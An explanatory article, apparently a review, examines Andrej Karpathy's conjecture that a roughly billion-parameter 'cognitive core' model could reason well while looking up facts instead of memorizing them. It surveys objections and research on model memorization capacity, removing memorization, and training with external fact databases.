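# Karpathy's "cognitive core" conjecture: can a small model reason well without memorized knowledge?

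## What Karpathy conjectured and why

The cognitive core is a hypothetical language model, small enough to run on a laptop or a phone, that keeps the procedures of thinking but gives up most memorized facts and looks them up when needed. The name comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Quartz's *Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic pretraining team* (2026). Karpathy guesses that a cognitive core would need about a billion parameters, compared with the roughly one trillion he estimated for the best models in October 2025.

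A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its size is the number of parameters it has, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. According to the University of New Mexico's AI Literacy Faculty Fellows site, each parameter is typically a 16-bit or 32-bit number that starts out random and changes billions of times during training. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes.

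Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It also acquires factual knowledge, meaning dates, names and definitions that it can state without looking them up. Memorization is storing such particulars in the parameters, as opposed to learning a rule that covers new cases. A model can also take facts from its context window, the text it can read directly while it answers. An external memory, such as a search engine or a database, can add documents to that window. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

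### How the idea developed

In July 2024 Karpathy posted that the race over model size was running "backwards", toward smaller models. In a passage reproduced by Simon Willison (2024), he wrote that current models are so large because training is wasteful and makes them memorize the internet. They can recite esoteric facts and even the SHA hashes of common numbers, which are strings of characters produced by a scrambling function that nobody would learn by heart. Karpathy compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which the student sees the first few words of an arbitrary web passage and has to recite the rest. The same text contains demonstrations of thinking, which he wanted the models to learn, but these are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data.

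He concluded from this that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because it takes large models to rewrite the training data into what he called "ideal, synthetic formats". Each generation of models would help produce the training data for the next, until a "perfect training set" remained. Even GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would be a strong model by 2024 standards if it were trained on that set. It might do a bit worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, because it would not remember all of its chemistry. The Decoder's report on the post gave GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, so the post already implied a model on the scale of a billion parameters.

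His post of 27 June 2025 was more about a product. It opens by describing "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), Karpathy imagined this model always on, by default, on every computer, as the kernel (the central program of an operating system) of a new kind of personal computing. It would also be natively multimodal, meaning it would handle images and sound as well as text. ExoBrain (2025), a newsletter published the same day, paraphrased his example: such a model would not have memorized that William the Conqueror died in 1087, but it could look up the date. ExoBrain discussed the post alongside Gemma 3n, a model Google had just released that fits on a smartphone.

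Karpathy gave his fullest account in October 2025, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that researchers should find ways to "remove some of the knowledge" and keep the core. He followed the interview with what Willison called an essay-length post of clarifications, in which he returned to the idea of making models worse at memorizing.

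### Four claims

The conjecture bundles together four claims, each of which could turn out true or false without settling the others:

1. A model's reasoning can be separated from its factual knowledge.
2. Memorized knowledge makes a model worse at unfamiliar tasks.
3. About a billion parameters is enough for the core.
4. The way to get there is to have a large model clean up the training data, and then to distill the small model from a large one.

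Claim 2, for instance, could be false even if the others are true. Knowledge might take up parameters without harming reasoning, in which case removing it would make models cheaper to run but no better at new problems. Reasoning might also be separable from knowledge but still need fifty billion parameters by itself.

Karpathy bases claim 1 on his view of what pretraining does. Patel had compared pretraining with evolution, arguing that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, so evolution must pass down an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does "two things that are unrelated". The model picks up knowledge, and it also becomes intelligent, because predicting text full of algorithmic patterns builds small circuits in the network. These circuits support abilities such as in-context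 learning, where a model works out how to do a task from the material in its context window. He said that "you don't need or want the knowledge."

Karpathy described thinking and knowledge as "entangled" in 2024 and "unrelated" in 2025. Both descriptions can hold if the two are mixed together in the training data but stored separately in the network. For example, a web page that works through a chemistry problem teaches some facts and a pattern of inference, and the network might store these in different places. Karpathy offered no measurement to support this hypothesis.

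He and Patel did discuss the difference between a fact in the parameters and a fact in the context window. Patel gave figures for a version of Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about 0.07 bits of parameter storage for each training token. The same model uses about 320 kilobytes of working storage for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy calls what is in the parameters a "hazy recollection" and compares the context window to working memory. A model that answers questions about a book from its parameters gets things roughly right, but it does much better with the full chapter in its context window. The ratio exaggerates the difference because the figures measure storage capacity, not the information actually held. Still, this is a good argument for looking things up, though it doesn't show whether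 a model could reason about the chapter after losing most of what it knew.

Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that a small model could reason well without memorized knowledge. People learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and apply them more generally only after much practice. Goedecke suggests that those examples may be "load-bearing", so a model that loses the knowledge of them may also lose the ability to use the technique.

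Claim 2 is bolder because it treats knowledge as a handicap. Karpathy supports it by comparing models with people. A language model can recite a random string after one or two passes of training on it, which no person could do after a single reading. He calls this human weakness a "feature" because people who can't remember the details have to look for the general pattern. He thinks models are distracted by all the pretraining documents they remember, and that this is part of why agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. With less memory, he said, "maybe they would be better".

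His own example was nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that he had just released and that covers every step of building a simple ChatGPT clone. It trains on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results at each step. Programmers who use PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, normally do this with a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP. Karpathy replaced DDP with his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the parameters. The coding models he tried kept suggesting DDP anyway. They also added error handling he didn't need and called outdated functions, and he judged the models "not net useful" for the job. He blamed "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things".

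This is thin evidence for claim 2. It is one programmer's experience with the models of autumn 2025, and nobody gave the same job to a model that had memorized less. Karpathy also reported a case that points the other way. When he rewrote one component in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to, the models were very helpful because, he said, "There's a ton of Rust code out there". When Patel asked why the models could not simply add published techniques to nanochat, Karpathy said that they have some knowledge of the techniques but cannot fit them to the custom assumptions of his code, which sounds more like weak reasoning than an excess of memorized knowledge.

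The complaint is also dated. By March 2026, Karpathy had stopped writing code by hand, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). On the No Priors podcast that month, he described directing agents for 16 hours a day (Versolexis, *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*). The agents discussed were general-purpose ones such as Claude Code, not models stripped of their knowledge.

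Claim 3 rests on Karpathy's low opinion of internet text. He told Patel that a random document from a leading lab's pretraining set is "total garbage", such as stock tickers, symbols and slop, rather than the *Wall Street Journal* article people imagine. Compressing all that takes a very big model, he argued, and most of the compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". A cleaner data set should therefore allow a much smaller model. The argument doesn't establish how small, since it supports ten billion parameters as well as it supports one billion.

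Goedecke mentions a reason the number might be high. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, who study the inner workings of models, found better abstractions in larger ones. In a small model, a question about dogs activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large model also has recognizable patterns for "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad abstractions and these take up space, then there is a limit to how much cleaning the data can shrink a model.

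The route in claim 4 adds a step to the 2024 staircase. Intelligent models would narrow the pretraining set down to its "cognitive components". Karpathy thought developers would then be more likely to distill the small model from a much better one, as they already do with almost every small model, than to train it on this set directly.

Elsewhere in the same interview, he described an obstacle to this plan, though he did not connect the two. He said that text written by models is "silently collapsed". Any one sample looks fine, but the samples are all alike, and training a model on too much of this text makes it worse. As an example, he joked that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. He called generating synthetic data that keeps the variety of human writing "a research problem". The problem applies directly to rewriting human documents into synthetic formats, as the 2024 post proposed, but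 filtering those documents mostly avoids it.

### The exchange on size

Patel asked how many bits the optimal core of intelligence would take up. Karpathy replied that the field had once expected ever-larger models, but that the best ones had since become smaller and still memorized far too much. He said he had predicted "a while back" that cognitive cores could be very good "at even a billion parameters". He also said that "in 20 years, you can have a very productive conversation" with a model of that size. He expected it to think more like a human, and to recognize when it lacked a fact and look it up.

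Patel was surprised that the number was so high. He said that models with one or two billion parameters were already very intelligent, and that gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model, was far better than the original GPT-4, which had more than a trillion. He asked why, given that trend, the core would need more than "tens of millions or millions" of parameters. He twice asked about ten years from now, although Karpathy had said 20, and Karpathy did not correct him.

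Karpathy first replied with the argument about garbage on the internet. Patel asked why even the distilled version would need a billion parameters. Karpathy said that distillation works extremely well, which if anything supports Patel's side. When Patel asked again, Karpathy said "I don't know", and then that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He felt that a billion was already a contrarian figure, but allowed that one could perhaps go "a little bit smaller". He gave no derivation for the figure, which is a round number based on his intuition as an experienced engineer.

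Karpathy ended with a reason for some kind of lower limit. He said that a model that looks everything up cannot think in its head, so "Some basic curriculum needs to be there for knowledge", without the esoteric parts.

Karpathy predicted that in twenty years people could have a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model that has to look up a good part of what it tells them. People often mistake this for a prediction that the model would match today's largest models. Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026*, for example, compares his billion with "the 200 billion to 1.8 trillion of current flagship models". The closest he came to predicting parity was his 2024 remark about GPT-2, which compares it with the models of that year and assumes a perfect training set that nobody has. Patel asked him separately how large the leading models themselves would become, and Karpathy said that he had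 no strong prediction.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He predicts that the hypothesis is wrong, because "knowledge and access to diverse context is integral to thinking". He writes that a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", and he gives young people as an example. He also disputes that poor memory helps people learn. Patel had pointed to small children, who forget almost everything and pick up languages easily. Mowshowitz replies that adults learn harder things, and that some of what children learn easily is partly built into their genes. He adds that star athletes can recall old plays in every detail and that this does not seem to hold them back.

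He says a billion parameters is too few and the whole approach is a mistake except for simple tasks on a phone, but he gives no more of a derivation for this than Karpathy gave for the opposite. His argument about garbage is more substantial. He says stock tickers and slop would be easy to filter out by now, so if the labs still train on such text, it must be useful. He holds this inference from the labs' behaviour loosely, but if he is right, the cleaning step in claim 4 would remove more than trivia.

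Mowshowitz's reading of the nanochat episode weakens claim 2 the most. He has also seen models repeatedly propose the same unwanted change, but he argues that the expectation behind it is reasonable, since almost nobody writes their own replacement for DDP. The problem, in his view, is that telling the model about the exception doesn't override this expectation. If so, the remedy is a model that responds better to its context window, and it doesn't need to forget DDP. Karpathy could answer that the expectation is so hard to override because the model has memorized so many examples of it. Telling these explanations apart would require models that differ in how much they have memorized and in little else.

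Karpathy's "basic curriculum" answers part of the case against claim 1, because a model with a sound general education would know more than the ignorant double Mowshowitz describes. Mowshowitz grants that carrying extra information takes computation, and that many tasks call for a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base", which is hard to distinguish from a curriculum. He and Karpathy therefore disagree mainly about how much knowledge the model has to keep. Including a curriculum also makes claim 3 harder to defend, because its contents have to fit into the same billion parameters as the reasoning.

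Search helps less with what Mowshowitz calls "high entropy thinking", which he believes depends most on diverse knowledge. A search engine returns results only for the queries it receives, and a model that has never stored an obscure fact may not search for it, however well it could reason with that fact.

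## Measurements of what trained models store

Karpathy's first claim is that reasoning and factual knowledge are separable. If so, they should leave different traces in a trained model. Researchers have looked for these traces by measuring how much a model can memorize, removing the parts responsible for memorization, and identifying the training documents that influenced its answers.

### How much a parameter can hold

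Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name and six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer, and chose nearly all of them at random. A model can't infer a random value from anything else it has learned, so it has to store the value. Randomness also makes the information easy to count. Specifying one of 300 possible universities, for example, takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. One person's attributes total about 47 bits.

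"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" describes models of many sizes trained from scratch on text about up to 20 million invented people. It uses each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must store, which came to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width. At that rate, one person's attributes take up about 24 parameters. The models could use these facts to answer questions as well as recite the sentences they came from.

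A model stores 2 bits per parameter only if it sees each fact about 1,000 times during training. After 100 exposures it stores 1 bit per parameter. When the training data had seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that saw each fact 100 times stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge than they did without junk. This gives some support to Karpathy's complaint about garbage in the pretraining data. However, adding a marker at the start of each useful passage, much like a website's domain name, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 without removing the junk.

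Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training small models on random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated

memorized bits = bits in the data − bits still needed to encode the data with the model's help.

This total rose as they added strings, then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

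The two numbers differ because the tests count different things. Morris and colleagues repeated the same strings verbatim and counted every bit that made the next token more predictable. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly reworded their biographies between exposures, so their models also had to learn some English, but only the names and attributes counted. Training length also differed, and neither team separated these effects. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a third set-up, with random labels, and reports only 0.78 bits. The constant clearly depends on the test, though these estimates are all within a factor of five.

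In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they suggest that large models may hold far more than earlier estimates indicate. But they count the embedding table separately. It stores one such list for every item in the vocabulary, and their vocabulary grew with the number of facts. Random facts don't compress, so at a fixed precision the total number of parameters must still grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.

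At the sizes Karpathy discusses, a billion parameters hold 250 megabytes at 2 bits each or 450 megabytes at 3.6 bits, and a trillion hold 250 to 450 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A billion-parameter model could therefore hold at least a seventh of that knowledge if it used all its capacity to store it, enough for a fairly generous version of Karpathy's "basic curriculum".

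These measurements limit how many facts can fit into a model, but they don't show how few parameters reasoning needs. If a trillion-parameter model used 99.9% of its parameters for facts, the remaining billion would be the cognitive core, but nobody has measured what share of a model's parameters is used for facts. The capacity experiments can't measure it because they use random data, which gives a model nothing to reason about.

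Facts and skills do behave differently in released models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from well known to very obscure. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no detectably better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small models have kept catching up with older large ones. One would expect this difference if better training can compress skills but not facts. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but doesn't estimate the size of any share.

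### Cutting memorization out of a model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire removed much of the memorization from a trained model and checked what else the model lost. They used OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data.

The method relies on the curvature of the loss, where the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply in some directions and hardly changes it in others, which are called flat. A single memorized passage has high curvature in some direction, because a small change there stops the model from reciting it correctly. But each passage has its own direction, so these directions look nearly flat when the curvature is averaged over millions of tokens, while a mechanism that many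 texts share still shows up as curved. The method therefore looks for memorized text in the flat directions of the average.

Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the signals going into each weight matrix (a grid of parameters) and the error signals coming back. From these they estimated the average curvature and split each matrix into components, ranked from most curved to flattest. They then edited two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, late in the network. In each matrix, they kept just enough of the most curved components to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

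| Task | Original model | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Trivia questions, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions, with the Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects in a description | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
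| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |

The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93–99% on factual questions that came with a source text, but 74–86% on factual questions from memory and 66–74% on maths. The loss of facts was close to the kind of forgetting Karpathy wants. Accuracy on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

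This is the most direct evidence for claim 1, but the arithmetic results are evidence against a clean split. Arithmetic is a procedure, and it suffered more than factual recall did. In one problem about sheep in three cities, both versions of the model correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the original added them up to 260 and the edited one to 220. Since only the final addition was wrong, a calculator could repair this kind of damage, much as a search engine can supply a missing fact. Counting objects is harder to delegate to a tool. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized its sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, removing the flat directions removes specialized skills along with memorized text.

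Some of the retained scores also mean little because the original model was close to guessing. In a task that required tracking three shuffled objects, it scored 34.8% before the edit and 37.2% after, while random guessing would score about 33%. The edit did not make the model smaller. Merullo and colleagues mention smaller models that specialize in reasoning only as a direction their results "could possibly suggest". They also expect that memorized text could resurface with further training.

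*CrispEdit* (2026) has since used their curvature estimate for model editing. It confines changes to low-curvature directions, which is meant to avoid damaging the model's base abilities.

### Whether memories rest on reasoning

Hong and colleagues (2025) reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity distinguishes reasoning questions from factual ones, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) does not dispute this. But a model could still use the same mechanisms to answer both kinds of question.

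Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found shared machinery of this kind. They trained small models from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and made about 5% of the training answers wrong. A model can produce these wrong answers only by memorizing them. For instance, it might learn that 3012 + 2473 is 7143 instead of 5485.

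The addition model learned to add before it memorized the wrong answers. About 4,000 steps into training, it gave the true sum for nearly all the corrupted problems, although it had never been trained on those sums. It kept computing true sums even after it had memorized the wrong answers. When Du and colleagues read out the model's best guess partway through the network, it was the true sum for about half of the corrupted problems. By the next layer, the memorized answer had replaced it in nearly every case.

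In the questions about people, a model has to identify Adam's mentor before it can find the mentor's crush. It doesn't need to know who the mentor is to recite a memorized wrong answer, but when Du and colleagues erased the mentor from the model's internal state, recall of the memorized answers got substantially worse. They warn that attempts to reduce memorization could therefore harm reasoning.

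Their own results make that warning less worrying for Karpathy, because they suggest that memorized answers can be removed without harming reasoning, even though damage to reasoning harms the memorized answers. The circuits for reasoning appeared to be a subset of those for memorization. In the addition model, memorizing an answer slightly shifted the activity of neurons that already did addition. When the researchers restored the activity from before memorization, the wrong answers largely disappeared and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%. However, the experiment covers only wrong answers to reasoning problems. A model can't compute a date such as 1087, so it may store it differently.

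Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on data in which up to 80% of the answers were wrong. The networks, much simpler than language models, learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. The correct rule takes the form of a regular wave in the parameters. Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect addition from a network whose normal output was mostly wrong by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Sorting whole neurons into those for the rule and those for memorization worked less well, because the same neurons carried both. Separating the rule from the memories well required a mathematical description of the rule, and nobody has such a description for reasoning in general.

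Liu and Lu also found that larger networks handled wrong answers in their training data better, and that memorizing and learning the rule compete more strongly when capacity is short. This favours clean training data for a small model, but it doesn't imply that obscure true facts are harmful, since they don't contradict any rule.

In a related result with real text, Morris and colleagues found that their models memorized individual passages until they were full, and only then began to learn general patterns. One theory they mention is that a full model has to share information between examples, which fits Karpathy's view that a poor memory is a "feature". Today's models are already far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text but can memorize only 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter.

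### Where reasoning comes from in the training data

Goedecke suspects that the concrete examples behind a technique are "load-bearing". In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined which training documents a model draws on when it reasons. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted for more or less in training. An exact test would require retraining the model without that document, and doing this for millions of documents would take far too much compute.

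"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" examined two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple maths, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

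The influential documents for reasoning tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or mathematics that explained how to find a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap. The models also relied less on any single document when reasoning than when answering factual questions.

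Goedecke is therefore probably right that worked examples teach the technique. But many documents taught the same technique, and the model did not need the particular numbers in any of them. A developer filtering the pretraining set would have to keep the worked examples, as Karpathy proposes. These results give no reason to think the finished model must also remember each one.

*Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that influence scores of this type pick out documents about the general concepts in a question rather than the specific trait under study. Documents about slopes, for example, might rank highly only because they mention slopes. Ruis and colleagues partly guarded against this with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and these mostly lacked the overlap. *Under the Influence* also treats the 30–55% success rate on facts as a shortcoming, since it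 means the method often misses the source of an answer. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a sample of the training data and studied only easy maths.

Two later papers address whether the examples must be factual or stored in the model. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract, structured data that contains no facts about the world improves ordinary pretraining afterwards. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), researchers added either facts or procedures to the prompts of reasoning models. Both helped, and procedures generally helped more. A small model might therefore look up some of its techniques as well as its facts, provided it can follow the techniques.

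The best evidence on Goedecke's side comes from *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that pairs questions about real documents with questions about fictitious ones. Both versions have the same structure and reasoning steps, and in both the document supplies the facts. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, by up to 15.7%. They rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so familiarity seems to help the reasoning itself. A cognitive core would often be in the same position as a model reading a fictitious document, because most of what it looked up would be new to it. But the benchmark tested models that had learned to reason about familiar things. A model that had always worked from unfamiliar documents might have a smaller drop on the fictitious versions, or might do worse on both.

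### Whether abstractions need size

Goedecke also objects that broad abstractions may not fit into a small model. Ruis and colleagues cite a supporting finding by Grosse and colleagues (2023) that larger models draw on training documents that relate to the answer more abstractly. In Ruis and colleagues' own study, the larger model also relied less on individual documents when it reasoned. Neither result shows how large a model must be to have useful abstractions, and neither involved small models trained on the cleaned-up data Karpathy has in mind.

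Experiments with looped models weaken the objection. A looped model runs the same layers several times, so it does more computation without more parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test on models with 1 to 40 million parameters and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared an ordinary 24-layer model of a billion parameters with looped models that had fewer layers but did the same amount of computation. The looped models were worse at answering factual questions from memory but much better at a set of elementary reasoning tasks, even though some were several times smaller. These results suggest that storing facts takes parameters, while at least some reasoning takes computation, which a small model can get by running for longer. However, elementary tasks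 may not require the broad abstractions Goedecke has in mind.

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) estimates how many parameters reasoning requires. Researchers trained models on networks of linked facts and tested them on links they had not seen. For any one network, a small model could do as well as a larger one, but the smallest sufficient size grew roughly in proportion to the network's complexity. A parameter could handle at most about 0.008 bits of that complexity, 250 times less than the 2 bits of fact it can store. The two kinds of bits measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that drawing conclusions from stored facts takes many more parameters than storing them, at least for a model that doesn't write out its steps. A model that stored fewer facts would need fewer parameters for this kind of reasoning. Whether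 a billion parameters is enough would depend on how many a model needs to reason about facts in its context window, which is a separate quantity.

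## Training experiments that move facts out of the model

When Merullo and colleagues cut memorization out of a finished model, its arithmetic suffered too. A cleaner test is to train a model that never needs to memorize so much, and to compare it with a control that does. Ordinary pretraining can't produce such a model. It adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = −log p(the token that actually comes next),

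averaged over all the training text. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", a low probability for "1769" raises the loss exactly as much as an equally low probability for the conclusion of an argument. The formula does not distinguish tokens that a model could work out from tokens that it could only remember.

*A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay that predicted small "pure-reasoner" models a few weeks before Karpathy's cognitive core post, calls this the main obstacle. Commenters proposed two remedies. One is to put the facts needed to predict the next token, but not the reasoning, into the context window during training, so that the model would gain nothing by memorizing those facts. A reply adds that this would suit distillation, because the large model could write out the facts and leave the reasoning to the small one.

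The other remedy is a different loss. If p is how often each continuation occurs in the data and q is the probability the model gives it, ordinary training in effect minimizes the sum of p log(p/q). This sum is large when the model gives a very low probability to a continuation that occurs in the data, so the model has to cover them all. Swapping p and q gives the sum of q log(q/p), which mainly penalizes continuations that the data lacks. A model can then do fairly well by learning one good continuation. Rewards for good answers, as in reinforcement learning, have a similar effect. But a birth date has only one right value, so the model still has to memorize it unless it is allowed to write something else, such as a search query.

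There is less evidence for the second remedy. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues for using rewards to separate reasoning from knowledge. It cites models that write code counting from zero even when instructed otherwise, which resembles Karpathy's trouble with DDP. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model during pretraining for writing out thoughts that make the next token easier to predict, and reports better results than ordinary pretraining with the same compute. But a thought that recalled Napoleon's birth date would earn the reward too, so this method doesn't discourage memorization.

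### Whether facts need more parameters than reasoning

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best balance depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and tested them on 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. For a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger than the usual optimum, while the best model for programming was smaller and trained on more text.

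The training data might have caused this difference, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. Increasing the share of data for a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But when the shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suggest this is probably because facts are harder to compress.

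This fits claim 1, that reasoning and factual knowledge are separable, but they ran the test with varied data only at the smallest budget. They also used code as a stand-in for reasoning, though programming requires plenty of memorized detail. The practical lesson for someone building a cognitive core is to choose a smaller model than usual and train it for longer. The study doesn't support any particular size for the core, because the best size for a given budget is not the smallest size that works.

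*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, the study of missing links in networks of facts, gives some support to claim 2, that memorized knowledge makes a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. Models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters had to infer, for example, that A is C's grandfather if A is B's father and B is C's father. Larger models better fitted the links they had trained on, but performance on unseen links improved with size only up to a point and then got worse. The largest models had overfitted, which means they had fitted the particular training examples at the expense of the rules behind them.

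This happened only after prolonged training. When the researchers compared the models at their best points in training instead of at the end, larger models could match the best small ones. Spare capacity therefore allows harmful memorization, but stopping training earlier prevents it. In most of the experiments on invented networks, the models saw each fact roughly 100 times, far more often than a model usually sees a page of web text. The researchers say their results don't apply directly to pretraining on real text.

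### Fetching facts from a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the first remedy. In the 2026 conference version, they call the models "limited memory" language models, which describes the network itself better.

The researchers define a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and 15 August 1769. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked such facts in 1,000 documents. After filtering these examples, the researchers used them to train an eight-billion-parameter model, which marked the facts in a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a copy of the corpus with a database query and its result inserted at each marked fact.

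The language model then trains on this copy, but the loss leaves out the tokens of each result. The model learns when to query the database, how to phrase the query and how to use the result, but it is not trained to predict the result itself. After training, the model writes a query whenever it needs a fact. A program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the context window, and the model continues writing.

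Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and compared each with a control of the same size trained on the same text without the queries. A reference source supported 14.0% of the statements in biographies written by the largest control, and 31.9% with the database. The second figure is close to the 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model 18 times as large. On a test of completing factual statements, the score rose from 52.0% to 58.1% with the database. The controls are a fairer comparison than Llama 2, which was trained on general web text, while the small models were trained only on Wikipedia.

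With the database disconnected, the same model scored 12.8% on biographies and 38.5% on completing statements. Both scores are below the control's, which suggests that many facts had moved out of the parameters. Some of the correct completions may be guesses from context, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the model.

On five tests of language understanding, the models with a database did about as well as the controls. Moving facts out did no visible harm, as claim 1 predicts, but it also didn't visibly help, though claim 2 suggests it should. These tests were only a sanity check, however. The study didn't cover questions that require combining several facts, and models this small reason poorly anyway.

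A successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), replaces written queries with vectors, lists of numbers that can express a request more flexibly. Its 360-million-parameter model predicts text better than models trained on 40 times more data. On SimpleQA-verified, a test of short factual questions, it scores level with GPT-4o-mini and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A database should help most on this kind of test, so the result is encouraging for fact lookup but doesn't measure reasoning.

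Apple's version stores its external memory as parameters instead of text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues fetched 18 million parameters related to each question's topic from a bank of 4.6 billion and added them to a 160-million-parameter model. This raised the model's average score on tests of specific knowledge from 34.1% to 40.3%, about the level of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. They left improving the small model's reasoning to future work.

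### A lookup table beside the network

The best test of whether moving facts also helps reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a large table of learned vectors that the network consults as it reads. They argue that ordinary models waste effort on recognizing fixed phrases. In one earlier analysis, a model needed about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" referred to a particular person. Engram is meant to make this a lookup:

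1. Before the lookup, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token.
2. At each position in the text, it takes the last two tokens and the last three. Eight hash functions, which turn any input into a seemingly arbitrary number, convert each group into row numbers in the table.
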